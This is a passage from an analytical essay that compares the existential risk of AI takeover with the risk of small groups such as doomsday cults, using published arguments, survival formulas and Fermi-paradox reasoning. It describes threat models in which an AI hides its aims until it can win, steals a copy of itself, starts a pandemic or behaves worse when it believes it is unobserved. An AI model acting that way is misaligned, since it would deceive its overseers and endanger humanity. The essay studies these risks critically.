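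Carlsmith later moved towards the commenter's view, raising his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. He took a job at Anthropic in 2025, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like it are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This figure has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it is not a straightforward update of his first estimate. The original calculation is unusually well suited to comparing AI takeover with empowered small groups because it excludes catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people.

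Carlsmith warns that splitting an argument into six premises can make it look misleadingly weak, because people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities and each extra premise then lowers the total. He also reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The small-group argument also has several steps, which could be divided further. The strength of either argument depends on how doubtful its premises are, and great confidence in takeover requires every premise to be nearly certain. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. For six premises to produce that figure, each would have to be about 99.9% likely on average. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that bypasses some of the premises, but confidence as high as Yudkowsky's would require those other routes to be very likely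 too.

### An opponent that adapts

Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI system differs from most other dangerous technology because it could work against the people trying to repair the damage it causes. Plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns can do terrible damage, but they do not resist repair in this way. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to such a system because they spread, but they cannot plan. A capable AI system could notice a countermeasure and look for a way around it.

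Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. In their illustrative story, a system called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. A doomsday cult's plan would end there, but Sable goes on to improve itself, build self-copying microscopic factories and cover the Earth with power plants.

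An AI system might be better able than a small group to pursue the survivors of a first attack. Carlsmith points out that biological weapons would not harm AI systems, which might also be able to operate in conditions that people could not survive. A system could release a pathogen, find out who was left and try another method. A cult that released a pathogen would be in danger from it and might have no second weapon. The system could have reason to kill people without hating them, if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources.

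An AI that took over might leave harmless survivors alone, but Carlsmith puts the probability that their permanent loss of power would still be an existential catastrophe at 95%. Survivors of a cult's attack could usually rebuild, which is a good reason to rank AI takeover higher among existential risks.

Kraus is less convinced by the story, in which Sable's developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI system during years of plague. He argues that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it overcomes, for example by protecting the model from theft or securing the laboratories. He also doubts that a moderately superhuman system could invent microscopic factories without a lot of slow experimental work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster tools. Nobody knows how much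 time that would save.

### Failures that many copies share

Human societies survive dangerous people partly because everyone else can restrain them. Amodei doubts that well-behaved AI systems would reliably restrain dangerous ones in the same way, because companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and most systems may derive from very few base models.

Suppose, for illustration, that any one person or AI model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Among a million people whose characters are independent, about 10,000 will be dangerous and 990,000 will be available to stop them. A million identical copies of one model have a 99% chance of all being safe and a 1% chance of all being dangerous. The expected number of dangerous individuals is the same in both cases, but if the copies are dangerous, there is no safe majority among them to stop the harm.

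In practice, copies of a model would not all behave the same way, because models behave differently in different circumstances. Kraus suggests using cheap language models to watch more advanced systems for signs of malice, and he thinks alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep any of these systems on their side. Amodei adds that a small misaligned fraction might still win if it could use weapons that favour the attacker. In that case the misaligned systems would be dangerous for the same reason as a small group of people, and a safe majority of AI systems would offer no more protection than a safe majority of humans does.

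### One attempt in a short time

According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity could solve alignment by trial and error, as people learned to fly by building aircraft that sometimes killed them. But they fear that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They compare the problem to building a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it.

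Small-group attacks vary in scale, so people can learn from the smaller ones. Aum's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which Amodei says killed 14 people, gave governments a warning. Like an AI takeover, a pathogen capable of ending civilisation would leave no second chance to prevent it, but attacks with weaker weapons might come first. AI failures also vary in scale, and Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of systems could help make the next one safe.

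Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Carlsmith is less absolute and thinks that, unless alignment turns out to be easy, the best hope is to get help from systems below superintelligence. But he considers this plan nowhere near good enough, because people would find it increasingly hard to judge the systems' work, and some of the systems might be working against them.

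Time might also be short. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, and that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors. He expects hidden faults to be especially dangerous as systems become more powerful than humans, because the systems then gain many new ways to act and to hide what they are doing.

The comparison with small groups also depends on how long the risk of AI takeover lasts. If a 5% risk is spread over 2021 to 2070, small groups would need about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year to match it. If the whole 5% falls within ten years, they would need about 0.5% a year to match it over that decade, though the risk from small groups could continue afterwards.

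### Whether systems would seek that much power

Critics of the takeover argument often accept that power is useful but deny that AI systems would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The takeover argument requires AI systems to care so little about such things that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of power to achieve their goals. He says most arguments for instrumental convergence show only that power would be useful.

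Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, a system can either shut down, which is a single permanent state, or enter a room with three states and stay in any one of them. Each of the four states has a different reward. If the system gives enough weight to future rewards, it will go to the state with the highest reward, which is in the room in three quarters of the possible arrangements of rewards. The general theorem shows that keeping options open tends to be best under most such arrangements, and shutting down closes off all other options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that systems of this kind would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

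Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the system can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states in which the system counts sheep, the highest reward falls there in nine of twelve arrangements. By the same reasoning, most systems would choose to count sheep forever. If so, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if systems would treat nine kinds of sheep-counting as no better than one, counting states is a poor guide to what they would do about shutdown. Thorstad also notes that the theorem describes what happens when someone shuffles a system's rewards, whereas an actual system has particular values.

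Thorstad's criticism of the theorem is convincing, because training is not a random shuffle, but it does not show that training will produce good values. For that, he relies partly on the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old fear that an AI system would interpret every instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about how a system would behave with real power, since a system with bad aims could give the same answer. Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it.

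Amodei agrees with Thorstad about part of the traditional argument. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague idea about incentives for proof, and that real models do not pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. They absorb many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. He worries that some of these traits could go wrong in persistent and destructive ways. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. Such a system would not need to reason its way from an ordinary goal to a desire for power, so Thorstad's objection to that inference would not apply. But Amodei's version is also less definite, since he says misalignment is a real risk with a measurable probability but rejects the claim that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first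 principles.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questions whether useful systems have to be so single-minded. Katja Grace, who also led the writing of AI Impacts' argument about catastrophic tools, imagines systems that plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable without treating every resource in the universe as a possible means to that end. If relentless maximisers are dangerous, customers have reason to prefer something milder. In one of her hopeful scenarios, demand is mainly for systems like GPT, which respond to inputs and do not pursue outcomes. That looks less likely now that, as Kraus notes, businesses are trying to build more autonomous, goal-directed agents, although an agent can still be much milder than a maximiser.

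Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI system's values would be fatal. People's values differ somewhat, and rule by a system whose values fell within that range might be no worse than rule by other people. Image generators learn what faces look like from examples and rarely leave out the nose, so perhaps AI systems can learn human values about as accurately. Grace acknowledges a weakness in this comparison, which is that a system might learn what its trainers want and pretend to share their values, while its real values could be nothing like theirs.

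Even an AI system with bad values might not attempt a takeover if it had easier ways to achieve its goals. Grace acknowledges that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but it would be an unreasonable way to pursue it. This objection is strong against systems slightly more capable than people, but it weakens as systems improve.

Grace's final objection is that the argument also applies to corporations. They have goals that differ from society's, are more capable than individuals, and seek power, yet they have not destroyed the world. One can answer that corporations consist of people, who limit both what a corporation can do and what it is willing to do. Grace accepts that this difference may exist but thinks the argument should then rely on it explicitly. She concludes that AI is a reasonable existential concern, but she does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly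 likely.

### Motives to prevent it and chances to correct it

The people who build and use AI systems have the most influence over takeover risk, and they have strong reasons to reduce it. They are normally trying to avoid a catastrophe, and they would be among its victims. Carlsmith lists regulation, legal liability, public anger and personal danger among the pressures that should make companies hesitate to release a system they cannot trust. Customers also want products that do as they ask. By contrast, a cult that wants to end the world works towards the catastrophe, and a government has to find a secret cult before it can stop it.

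These motives may be too weak, because much of the harm from a release would fall on others. A cautious company can lose business to a careless one, and any test or restriction that makes a system less capable puts its developer at a disadvantage. Amodei worries most about the least responsible companies and about competition that leaves less time for safety. A well-meaning company could also release a dangerous system because it believes the system is safe.

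Earlier failures might correct such beliefs. Carlsmith can imagine AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, causing harm that humans manage to contain. Each incident could lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans. Countries have shown such restraint before, cutting back on nuclear power after accidents and largely avoiding human cloning. Kraus makes a similar point when he says that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume society will sleepwalk into superintelligence.

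They answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Carlsmith warns more specifically that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after release and act only when people could no longer stop it. Correction works best if dangerous systems are impatient or clumsy, or if early ones fail in public. It works badly if a system can conceal its aims until it is strong enough to win, or if capabilities improve too quickly for people to respond to the first incidents.

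### Dependence on human work

AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair. Carlsmith notes that a system seeking power might need laboratories and factories, that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that projects on this scale are hard to hide. Grace argues that human power comes mainly from large societies and their accumulated knowledge, and much less from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and one more genius would not have made it quick. People can also limit an AI system's power by refusing to let it own property or make important decisions.

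Her comparison applies best to a single system. Amodei's country of geniuses would have millions of workers, who could control existing robots and vehicles while designing better ones. He adds that people already often act on behalf of others they have never met. Carlsmith writes that a system could pay, persuade or threaten people to get them to work for it, and he expects more of the world's infrastructure to be automated by the time such systems exist.

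An AI system that planned ahead would still have reason to cooperate with people until machines could replace them, because it would soon shut down if it killed the workers who kept its power stations running. A cult that wants everyone dead, including its own members, has no such reason to wait. As long as AI systems need human labour, a plague from a small group could therefore come sooner than one from an AI system. This dependence would protect people less as companies automated more of the work, and people might not notice when the protection was gone.

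## Mathematical models of many people able to cause disaster

The risk that a small group will end civilisation depends on how many people are able to do it and how likely each of them is to try. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) uses two such quantities to model how long civilisations last. Sotos observes that few people have so far had the power to end the Earth's technical civilisation, but that biotechnology may give similar power to thousands or millions. His model gives humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave. The formula is simple and correct given its assumptions, but the result depends heavily on the numbers he chose.

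### The formula

Let *E* be the number of actors able to end civilisation, and *P* the probability that a given actor does so in any one year. The probability that an actor does not end civilisation that year is 1 − *P*. If the actors behave independently, civilisation survives the year with probability (1 − *P*)ᴱ, and survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ.

When *P* is very small, this is almost exactly e⁻ᴱᴾʸ, where e is about 2.718. The median lifetime, the number of years after which the chance of survival has fallen to one half, is (ln 2)/(*EP*), or about 0.7/(*EP*). The mean lifetime is just under 1/(*EP*), and is longer than the median because a few civilisations last a very long time.

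In one of Sotos's cases, 10,000 actors each have a one-in-ten-million chance of ending civilisation in any year. Multiplying the two numbers gives an annual hazard, *EP*, of 0.001, and the total risk reaches 1% after about ten years. In another case, a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year, and civilisation's median lifetime is about 700 years. *EP* is the same in both cases, so they describe the same risk over different periods, even though the first sounds urgent and the second fairly comfortable.

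If someone had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending civilisation each year and had been alive since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, there would be only about a 6% chance that they would have done it by now. A million such people would probably end civilisation within a thousand years. The model's main insight is that if only ten people had this power, each could be 100,000 times as dangerous without making the overall hazard any higher. Reliability that would be more than adequate for a few heads of government would be far too low if everyone with a biology degree had the same power.

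### Who belongs in the count

Sotos's proxy for *E* was the roughly 180,000 people with five or more papers in PubMed, the main public database of biomedical papers. With that many actors, the formula gives a median lifetime of about 39 years if *P* is one in ten million, and about 390 years if *P* is one in a hundred million.

Publishing papers is a poor proxy for the ability to end civilisation. Author lists include supervisors who no longer work in the laboratory and statisticians who never have, while many capable technicians and military researchers publish little or nothing. More seriously, a pathogen able to end civilisation may be impossible, in which case nobody could make one and the formula gives a risk of zero. If one in a thousand of the 180,000 could make one, the median at a *P* of one in ten million would be about 39,000 years instead of 39. The PubMed figure is more useful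 as a guess at how many people would have the power if such a pathogen were possible and ordinary research experience were enough to make it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives an estimate closer to the relevant skill. Luca Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, considers "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. He divides people by training, then estimates what share of each group could make a virus, how many would try in a year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer viruses (90% range: 23,000 to 405,000) and that the chance of a lone-wolf epidemic is 0.15% a year. If AI systems coached people through laboratory work and planning, and nobody added further safeguards, he estimates that these figures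 would be 981,000 people and 1.0% a year.

The 89,000 and Sotos's 180,000 are surprisingly close for such different methods, but both are closer to counts of people with the right skills than of people who could end civilisation. Dividing Righetti's current risk by his number of people gives each of them, on average, a yearly chance of about 1.7 in 100 million of causing an epidemic. In his AI scenario the average falls to about 1 in 100 million, because he assumes that the people who gain the ability are less likely to use it. He puts the share who would try to make a virus in a given year at about 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, but at only 0.06 per million for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, even with AI help. *E* rises elevenfold in his scenario but the hazard rises only about sevenfold, so a model that raised *E* and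 left *P* unchanged would overstate the increase in hazard.

These chances are about what Sotos's formula needs to give a median of centuries, but they are for an epidemic rather than the end of civilisation. Righetti's central estimate of the deaths from such an epidemic is 2.5 million, and his 90% range stops at 10 million, or about 0.1% of humanity. His hazards imply a median wait for an epidemic of about 460 years at present and about 70 years in the AI scenario. If one such epidemic in a thousand ended civilisation, which is an illustration and not anyone's estimate, the median waits for the end of civilisation would be about 460,000 years and 70,000 years. Whether the answer is alarming or reassuring therefore depends mostly on how often an epidemic would end civilisation, and nobody has any direct evidence about that.

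### A thousand releases a year

Joshua Cooper, a mathematician at the University of South Carolina, had proposed a similar danger six years earlier in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations when the universe seems to offer so many places for them. Cooper argues that almost as soon as any species can travel in space, it works out its own genetic chemistry with the computers that helped it build rockets, and that some individual then uses this knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

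Cooper also simulated the process. According to Sotos's summary, the simulation's inputs imply about a thousand pathogen releases a year, but the average civilisation survives for 8,000 years. These figures look contradictory because, if every release ended civilisation, it would survive for only about nine hours on average.

A civilisation that lasts 8,000 years with a thousand releases a year goes through eight million of them, so almost every release must fail to end it. If each release has the same independent chance of ending civilisation, that chance must be about one in eight million. The annual hazard is then about one in 8,000, an eighth of the hazard in Sotos's two cases. Alternatively, most releases might kill part of the population, which then recovers, and civilisation ends only after an exceptionally bad release or an unlucky run of them. The figures don't show which of these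 rules Cooper used.

The rule affects how much readers should trust the result. A thousand releases a year might pass almost unnoticed if most killed nobody, but if a release usually killed thousands of people, it is hard to believe that the civilisation would go 8,000 years without improving its defences. Nothing like a thousand releases a year happens on Earth, so at least one of the simulation's inputs does not describe the present world.

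### Failures, learning and imitation

An actor in Sotos's formula either does nothing or ends civilisation, but real attempts can also fail. The simplest correction is to multiply the number of actors by the yearly chance that each one tries and by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, Sotos's 700 years would become 70,000. One can include the chance of success in *P* without changing the formula, but it is easy to forget when guessing *P* from how many people are murderous.

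Failed attacks can also lead people to improve their defences, making the next attack less likely to succeed. Suppose the first serious attack has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, and each failure halves the chance for the next. Even with unlimited attacks, the chance that one ever succeeds is then about 19%. If each failure reduced the chance by only a tenth, the total would be about 64%. With no learning, civilisation would probably end by the seventh attack, and the chance of surviving would keep falling towards zero as the attacks continued.

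These examples assume that weaker attacks come first. The simple formula is most realistic for a technology that goes quickly from harmless to fatal.

The formula treats attackers as independent, but Bostrom's point that a well-known attack becomes an obvious option for others suggests that attackers can also learn from one another. If each failed attack inspired 0.5 more on average, the total number of attacks would double. If each inspired more than one on average, a single failure could set off an ever-growing number of attacks. This problem arises only if attacks can fail, because a successful first attack would leave nobody to imitate it.

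Dependence between attacks can also reduce the risk. Suppose a hundred attacks will occur over a long period and any one of them would end civilisation. If they are spread evenly, civilisation ends early in the period, when the first arrives. If a common cause makes them all happen in the same week, civilisation may survive for a long time before that week. In both cases the ninety-nine attacks after the first add nothing, so estimating *P* from a count of attacks requires knowing how many separate occasions they represent.

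### A hazard that changes

A constant hazard, however small, makes destruction certain in the long run. But if *E* and *P* change, the hazard can fall. The chance of survival then depends on the sum of the hazards over all the years, which can stay finite.

The hazard of 0.001 a year from Sotos's cases gives a median lifetime of about 700 years. If the hazard doubles every ten years, perhaps because ever more people gain the ability to cause disaster, the median falls to 56 years. If it instead halves every ten years, the total risk over the whole future is only about 1.4%. Both scenarios begin with the same number of equally dangerous people, so no one could tell them apart by measuring *E* and *P* today.

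The hazard could also rise and then fall. If it were 1% a year for twenty years and negligible afterwards, the total risk would be about 18%. This would fit the dangerous period Bostrom describes between the arrival of a weapon and the arrival of an affordable defence, and a civilisation that survived it could last indefinitely. A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable approximation over a few decades, but a very strong assumption over thousands of years.

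### Differences between people and between civilisations

The formula gives every actor the same *P*. Real people differ enormously, and for a given average *P*, that variation makes survival less likely. If each of a million actors has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation this year, civilisation has about a 37% chance of surviving the year. If instead one actor is certain to end it and the rest are certain not to, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of survival is zero.

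For a given average risk per person, differences between people usually have a tiny effect on the total risk. If a million people have an average yearly chance of one in a billion of causing a disaster, the total yearly risk is 0.09995% when they are all equally dangerous and 0.1% when only one of them is dangerous. The differences change the total much only if some people are individually likely to succeed. They matter more for prevention, because finding one dangerous person would remove the whole risk in the second case and almost none of it in the first.

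Variation between civilisations has the opposite effect and can greatly increase the share that survive. Suppose that half of all civilisations have no hazard and half have a hazard of 0.002 a year, for an average of 0.001. About half will survive 10,000 years, compared with only about one in 22,000 if every civilisation had a hazard of 0.001. The same reasoning applies to a single civilisation whose hazard nobody knows. Someone who thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 0.002 should expect a much better chance of long-term survival than someone who is sure it is 0.001.

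Sotos calculates that only about one civilisation in 10²⁴ remains after 80 times the median survival time, because the number of survivors halves each time that period passes. With a hazard of 0.001, this takes about 56,000 years. He notes that losses this severe would be compatible with the Great Filter. But the calculation requires every civilisation in the group to have the same median survival time, and therefore practically the same hazard.

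If hazards instead vary between civilisations according to an exponential distribution with mean *m*, low hazards are common and high ones increasingly rare. A civilisation with hazard *h* survives *y* years with probability e⁻ʰʸ, and averaging this over the distribution gives 1/(1 + *my*). The table compares the two assumptions for an illustrative average hazard of 0.001 a year.

| Years | Share surviving if all have the same hazard | Share surviving if hazards vary exponentially |
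|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 56,000 | About 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 57 |

The difference arises because dangerous civilisations destroy themselves early, leaving the safer ones. Among those that last 56,000 years, the average hazard is only about 1 in 57,000 a year. The expected lifetime in this example is infinite because a few civilisations have hazards so close to zero that they last for an extremely long time.

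*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the absence of aliens, and that it would do little to resolve the paradox if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves. If one civilisation in 57 survives, the figure is lower still, at about 98%. With this much variation in the hazard, a model in which practically every civilisation destroys itself becomes one that does little to resolve the paradox, even though the average hazard is the same.

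The exponential distribution is mathematically convenient, but no evidence supports it over others. It also favours survival, because it includes civilisations that are almost perfectly safe. Suppose instead that every civilisation's hazard is at least one in 10,000 a year and that the rest of the hazard varies exponentially, with the same overall average. Only about one in 14,000 civilisations would then survive 56,000 years. The long-run result depends almost entirely on how safe the safest civilisations are, so a defender of Sotos would have to argue that no civilisation ever becomes very safe.

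Variation also affects Sotos's result about the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying several factors, including *L*, the average time for which they remain detectable. He shows that *L* is less than 1/(*EP*). That limit is valid if all civilisations share one value of *EP*, but it can be far too low if *EP* varies and the average is used. If *EP* were 0.01 for half of them and one in a million for the other half, its average would be about 0.005, giving a limit of 200 years, but the average lifetime would be about 500,000 years.

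None of this is very reassuring about the next hundred years. The two assumptions give almost the same result in the first row of the table, because only the average hazard matters much over a period that is short compared with the expected lifetime. Righetti's 90% range for the current annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of seventy. The upper part of such a range contributes most to the average, so it deserves weight in planning for the next few decades.

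### Takeover in the same units

The same mathematics lets us compare a one-off risk of AI takeover with a yearly risk from small groups. If the one-off risk is *q* and the annual hazard is *h*, the cumulative risk from small groups equals the takeover risk after −ln(1 − *q*)/*h* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a one-off risk of 10%, the numerator is about 0.105. The table gives the number of years for different risks and hazards. All its inputs are illustrative, though the 5% takeover risk is close to Carlsmith's first estimate.

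| Annual hazard from small groups | Years to match a 5% takeover risk | Years to match 10% | Years to match 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 11 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 105 | 693 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,100 | 10,500 | 69,000 |

Estimates of takeover risk differ by a factor of ten or more, but plausible values for the small-group hazard differ by much more, as the range from Sotos's decades to the illustrative 460,000 years suggests. The hazard is therefore the larger source of uncertainty in this comparison. At one in 100,000 a year, the cumulative risk from small groups would take about a thousand years to match even a 1% takeover risk. At one in ten a year, as in a world with something like Bostrom's easy nukes, it would match a 10% takeover risk in about a year.

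The table also treats every collapse in Sotos's model as permanent. If only one in ten were permanent, small groups with an annual hazard of 0.001 would take about 1,050 years, instead of 105, to match a 10% takeover risk as a source of existential catastrophe.

The order of events matters too. Suppose that the hazard from small groups is 0.001 a year, and that a transition to very powerful AI after twenty years carries a 10% risk of takeover. Small groups then have a 2.0% probability of causing a catastrophe before the transition, which leaves a 9.8% chance that takeover comes first. If AI protects people so well after the transition that the hazard falls to zero, the probability that small groups cause a catastrophe during the century stays at 2.0%. It is 8.8% if the hazard remains at 0.001, and 51% if AI makes attacks easier and the hazard rises to 0.01. The risk of takeover is the same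 in all three cases, so the ranking over the century depends on how a successful transition changes the hazard from small groups.

Sotos allows *E* to include machines. An AI system able to end civilisation would then count as one more actor, and the total hazard would be the sum of the hazards from humans and machines. Comparing the two dangers still requires a separate count for each.

Independence is a much worse assumption for machines than for people, because copies of one model may share its faults. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk that year would be 63%. If a million copies of a model each had the same chance, but either all acted or all refrained, the risk could be as low as one in a million. The number of independently trained models is therefore probably a better guide to *E* than the number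 of copies in use.

Counted that way, takeover could become an annual hazard. If ten companies each released a new model every year, and each model had an independent 0.1% chance of taking over, the risk would be about 1% a year for as long as companies kept releasing models with that chance. The cumulative risk would reach 10% after about eleven years.

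## What the absence of visible alien civilisations implies

If technology eventually lets a few people destroy any civilisation that develops it, civilisations everywhere should be short-lived. Astronomers have found no sign of any civilisation beyond Earth, and several writers treat that silence as evidence about humanity's future. The silence might also help in comparing the danger from small groups with the danger from AI takeover, because a civilisation that kills itself falls silent, while an AI system that has taken over might spread through space, where people could see it.

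### The silent sky and the Great Filter

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) explains why it is puzzling that we see none. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A civilisation could explore the whole galaxy with von Neumann probes, robotic spacecraft that mine raw materials where they land and build copies of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, a single one could fill the galaxy with its probes.

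*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) describes a path of nine stages, from a suitable star system through simple cells, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals to humanity's present position, and finally an explosion of colonies. At least one step, the filter, must be much harder than it looks. Humanity may have a long future if our ancestors have already taken that step. If it is still ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage fails, and ours probably will too.

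For this reason Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably have started on millions of others, so the early steps could not account for much of the filter. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than fossils of bacteria, because they would rule out more of the steps behind us.

The history of life on Earth gives only weak clues about which steps were hard. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) suggests that the origin of life may be an unlikely candidate for a hard step, because life appeared fairly soon after the planet became habitable. Hanson shows how such timing can mislead. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. They will almost always fail, but when they succeed, the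 third lock takes 0.20 hours on average and the fourth and fifth take about 0.24 hours each, so the hardest lock looks no harder than one that is ten times easier. Similarly, people can only exist on a planet where every step succeeded in time, so the time a hard step took on Earth reveals little about how rare it is elsewhere.

Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. He counts about nine hard biological steps and adds two others, the right kind of star system at the start and the avoidance of self-destruction at the end. If each of these eleven steps had a 1% chance of success, one star in 10²² would produce an expanding civilisation, and the observable universe has roughly 10²² stars. Most of the filter would then be behind us, but humanity would still have only a 1% chance of avoiding self-destruction.

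### Whether small groups could be the filter

According to Bostrom, a technology could plausibly be the Great Filter if virtually every advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery almost always leads to existential disaster. Biotechnology might meet the first condition, because its uses in medicine and farming give a civilisation good reasons to develop it even without any interest in weapons. Civilisations probably also develop it before they can live around other stars, when one pathogen could still reach everyone. Cooper and Sotos tried to model this danger.

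The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose that ten million civilisations reach our stage. If each has a 10% chance of destroying itself, about nine million survive, and we should see many of them. Even a 99% chance would leave about 100,000. To leave less than one survivor on average, the danger must destroy more than 9,999,999 civilisations in every ten million.

Hanson measures the filter in factors of ten, so a filter that lets through one star in 10²² has 22 of them. A danger that destroys 99% of civilisations accounts for two of these factors, but one that destroys 10% accounts for only about a twentieth of one. Most dangers worth worrying about are therefore far too weak to explain why we see no alien civilisations. A 10% chance of extinction would be a good reason for drastic action on Earth, but it would make almost no difference to how many civilisations astronomers should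 expect to see. Conversely, *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) estimates that if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead, humanity has less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonisation.

It is hard to believe that small groups could destroy civilisations so reliably. Nearly every intelligent species would need members who were malicious or careless enough, and nearly every society would have to fail to stop them. In the mathematical models, a minority of unusually safe civilisations can greatly increase the number of long-term survivors. *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (Howell, 2014) reports a similar doubt from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who studied existential risk. He named widely distributed biotechnology as a possible filter, but he said it would be extraordinary for all civilisations to suffer political failures as similar as those behind climate change.

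Hanson also objects in *Two Types of Future Filters* that killing a civilisation may only delay the next one. He estimates that the Earth can support life for another 1.5 billion years. If a disaster killed every human but spared other animals, evolution might produce something like humans again, since some of those animals already have large brains. Even a disaster that killed most multicellular life would probably leave complex cells and sexual reproduction, which may have been the difficult steps in evolution.

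Suppose a new technological species could evolve on Earth every ten million years, and there was time for 150 more. If each had a 99% chance of destroying itself, there would still be a 78% chance that at least one survived. Even at 99.9%, the chance would be about 14%. A plague that killed only humans would be an existential catastrophe for humanity, but it would be a poor explanation for the absence of visible alien civilisations unless new intelligent species hardly ever evolve or nearly all of them destroy themselves too.

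*Two Types of Future Filters* also describes a failure caused by too much coordination. A world government might forbid travel to other stars because it feared that colonists would escape its control and eventually overpower it. If it kept up the ban for as long as life survived, the civilisation would remain invisible. Hanson thinks this is about as worrying as disasters caused by too little coordination. This makes it harder to infer from the absence of visible aliens that small groups tend to destroy civilisations, because the worldwide policing that might stop such groups could itself keep civilisations at home.

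### Why a takeover might be visible

Hanson also pointed out that AI takeover is a poor explanation for the absence of visible alien civilisations. He wrote of possible future disasters that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis quotes him in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") and credits Katja Grace with a much more detailed discussion a couple of years earlier.

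The argument is that the Great Filter has to prevent all expanding civilisations, including those made of machines. An AI system that took over to gain resources would find most of them beyond its home planet. If takeover were the usual fate of civilisations like ours, some of these systems should have spread far enough for us to see them, or should have reached the solar system before humans evolved. Howell reports that Hanson gave much the same reply to Snyder-Beattie's suggestion that machine intelligence might be the filter, saying that the robots would go out into space and leave traces of their own.

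Lewis concludes that the belief that the filter lies ahead conflicts with the belief that AI takeover is the main risk, though both are common. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations fail after reaching our stage and evidently do not leave expanding machines behind, so we should doubt that takeover is the main risk. Anyone confident that it is the main risk should think that few civilisations ever reached our stage, a conclusion that people who worry about takeover can accept. One commenter on Lewis's post wrote that researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had never thought that AI explained the filter.

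However, a system might take over without expanding. Another commenter suggested that its goals might not require resources outside its own solar system, for example if its only goal were to stimulate its own reward signal. That could easily be true of some systems, but it would have to be true of practically all of them to explain the absence of visible alien civilisations. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost any goal is a reason to seek more power.

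The absence of visible alien civilisations is also evidence against the existence of civilisations that kept control of their AI, since they too could have sent out probes and nobody has seen any. If friendly and unfriendly systems are equally likely to expand, this absence favours silent self-destruction over takeover and over survival by the same amount, so it does not show whether takeover or survival is more common. It is therefore not evidence that a civilisation which builds powerful AI will probably keep control.

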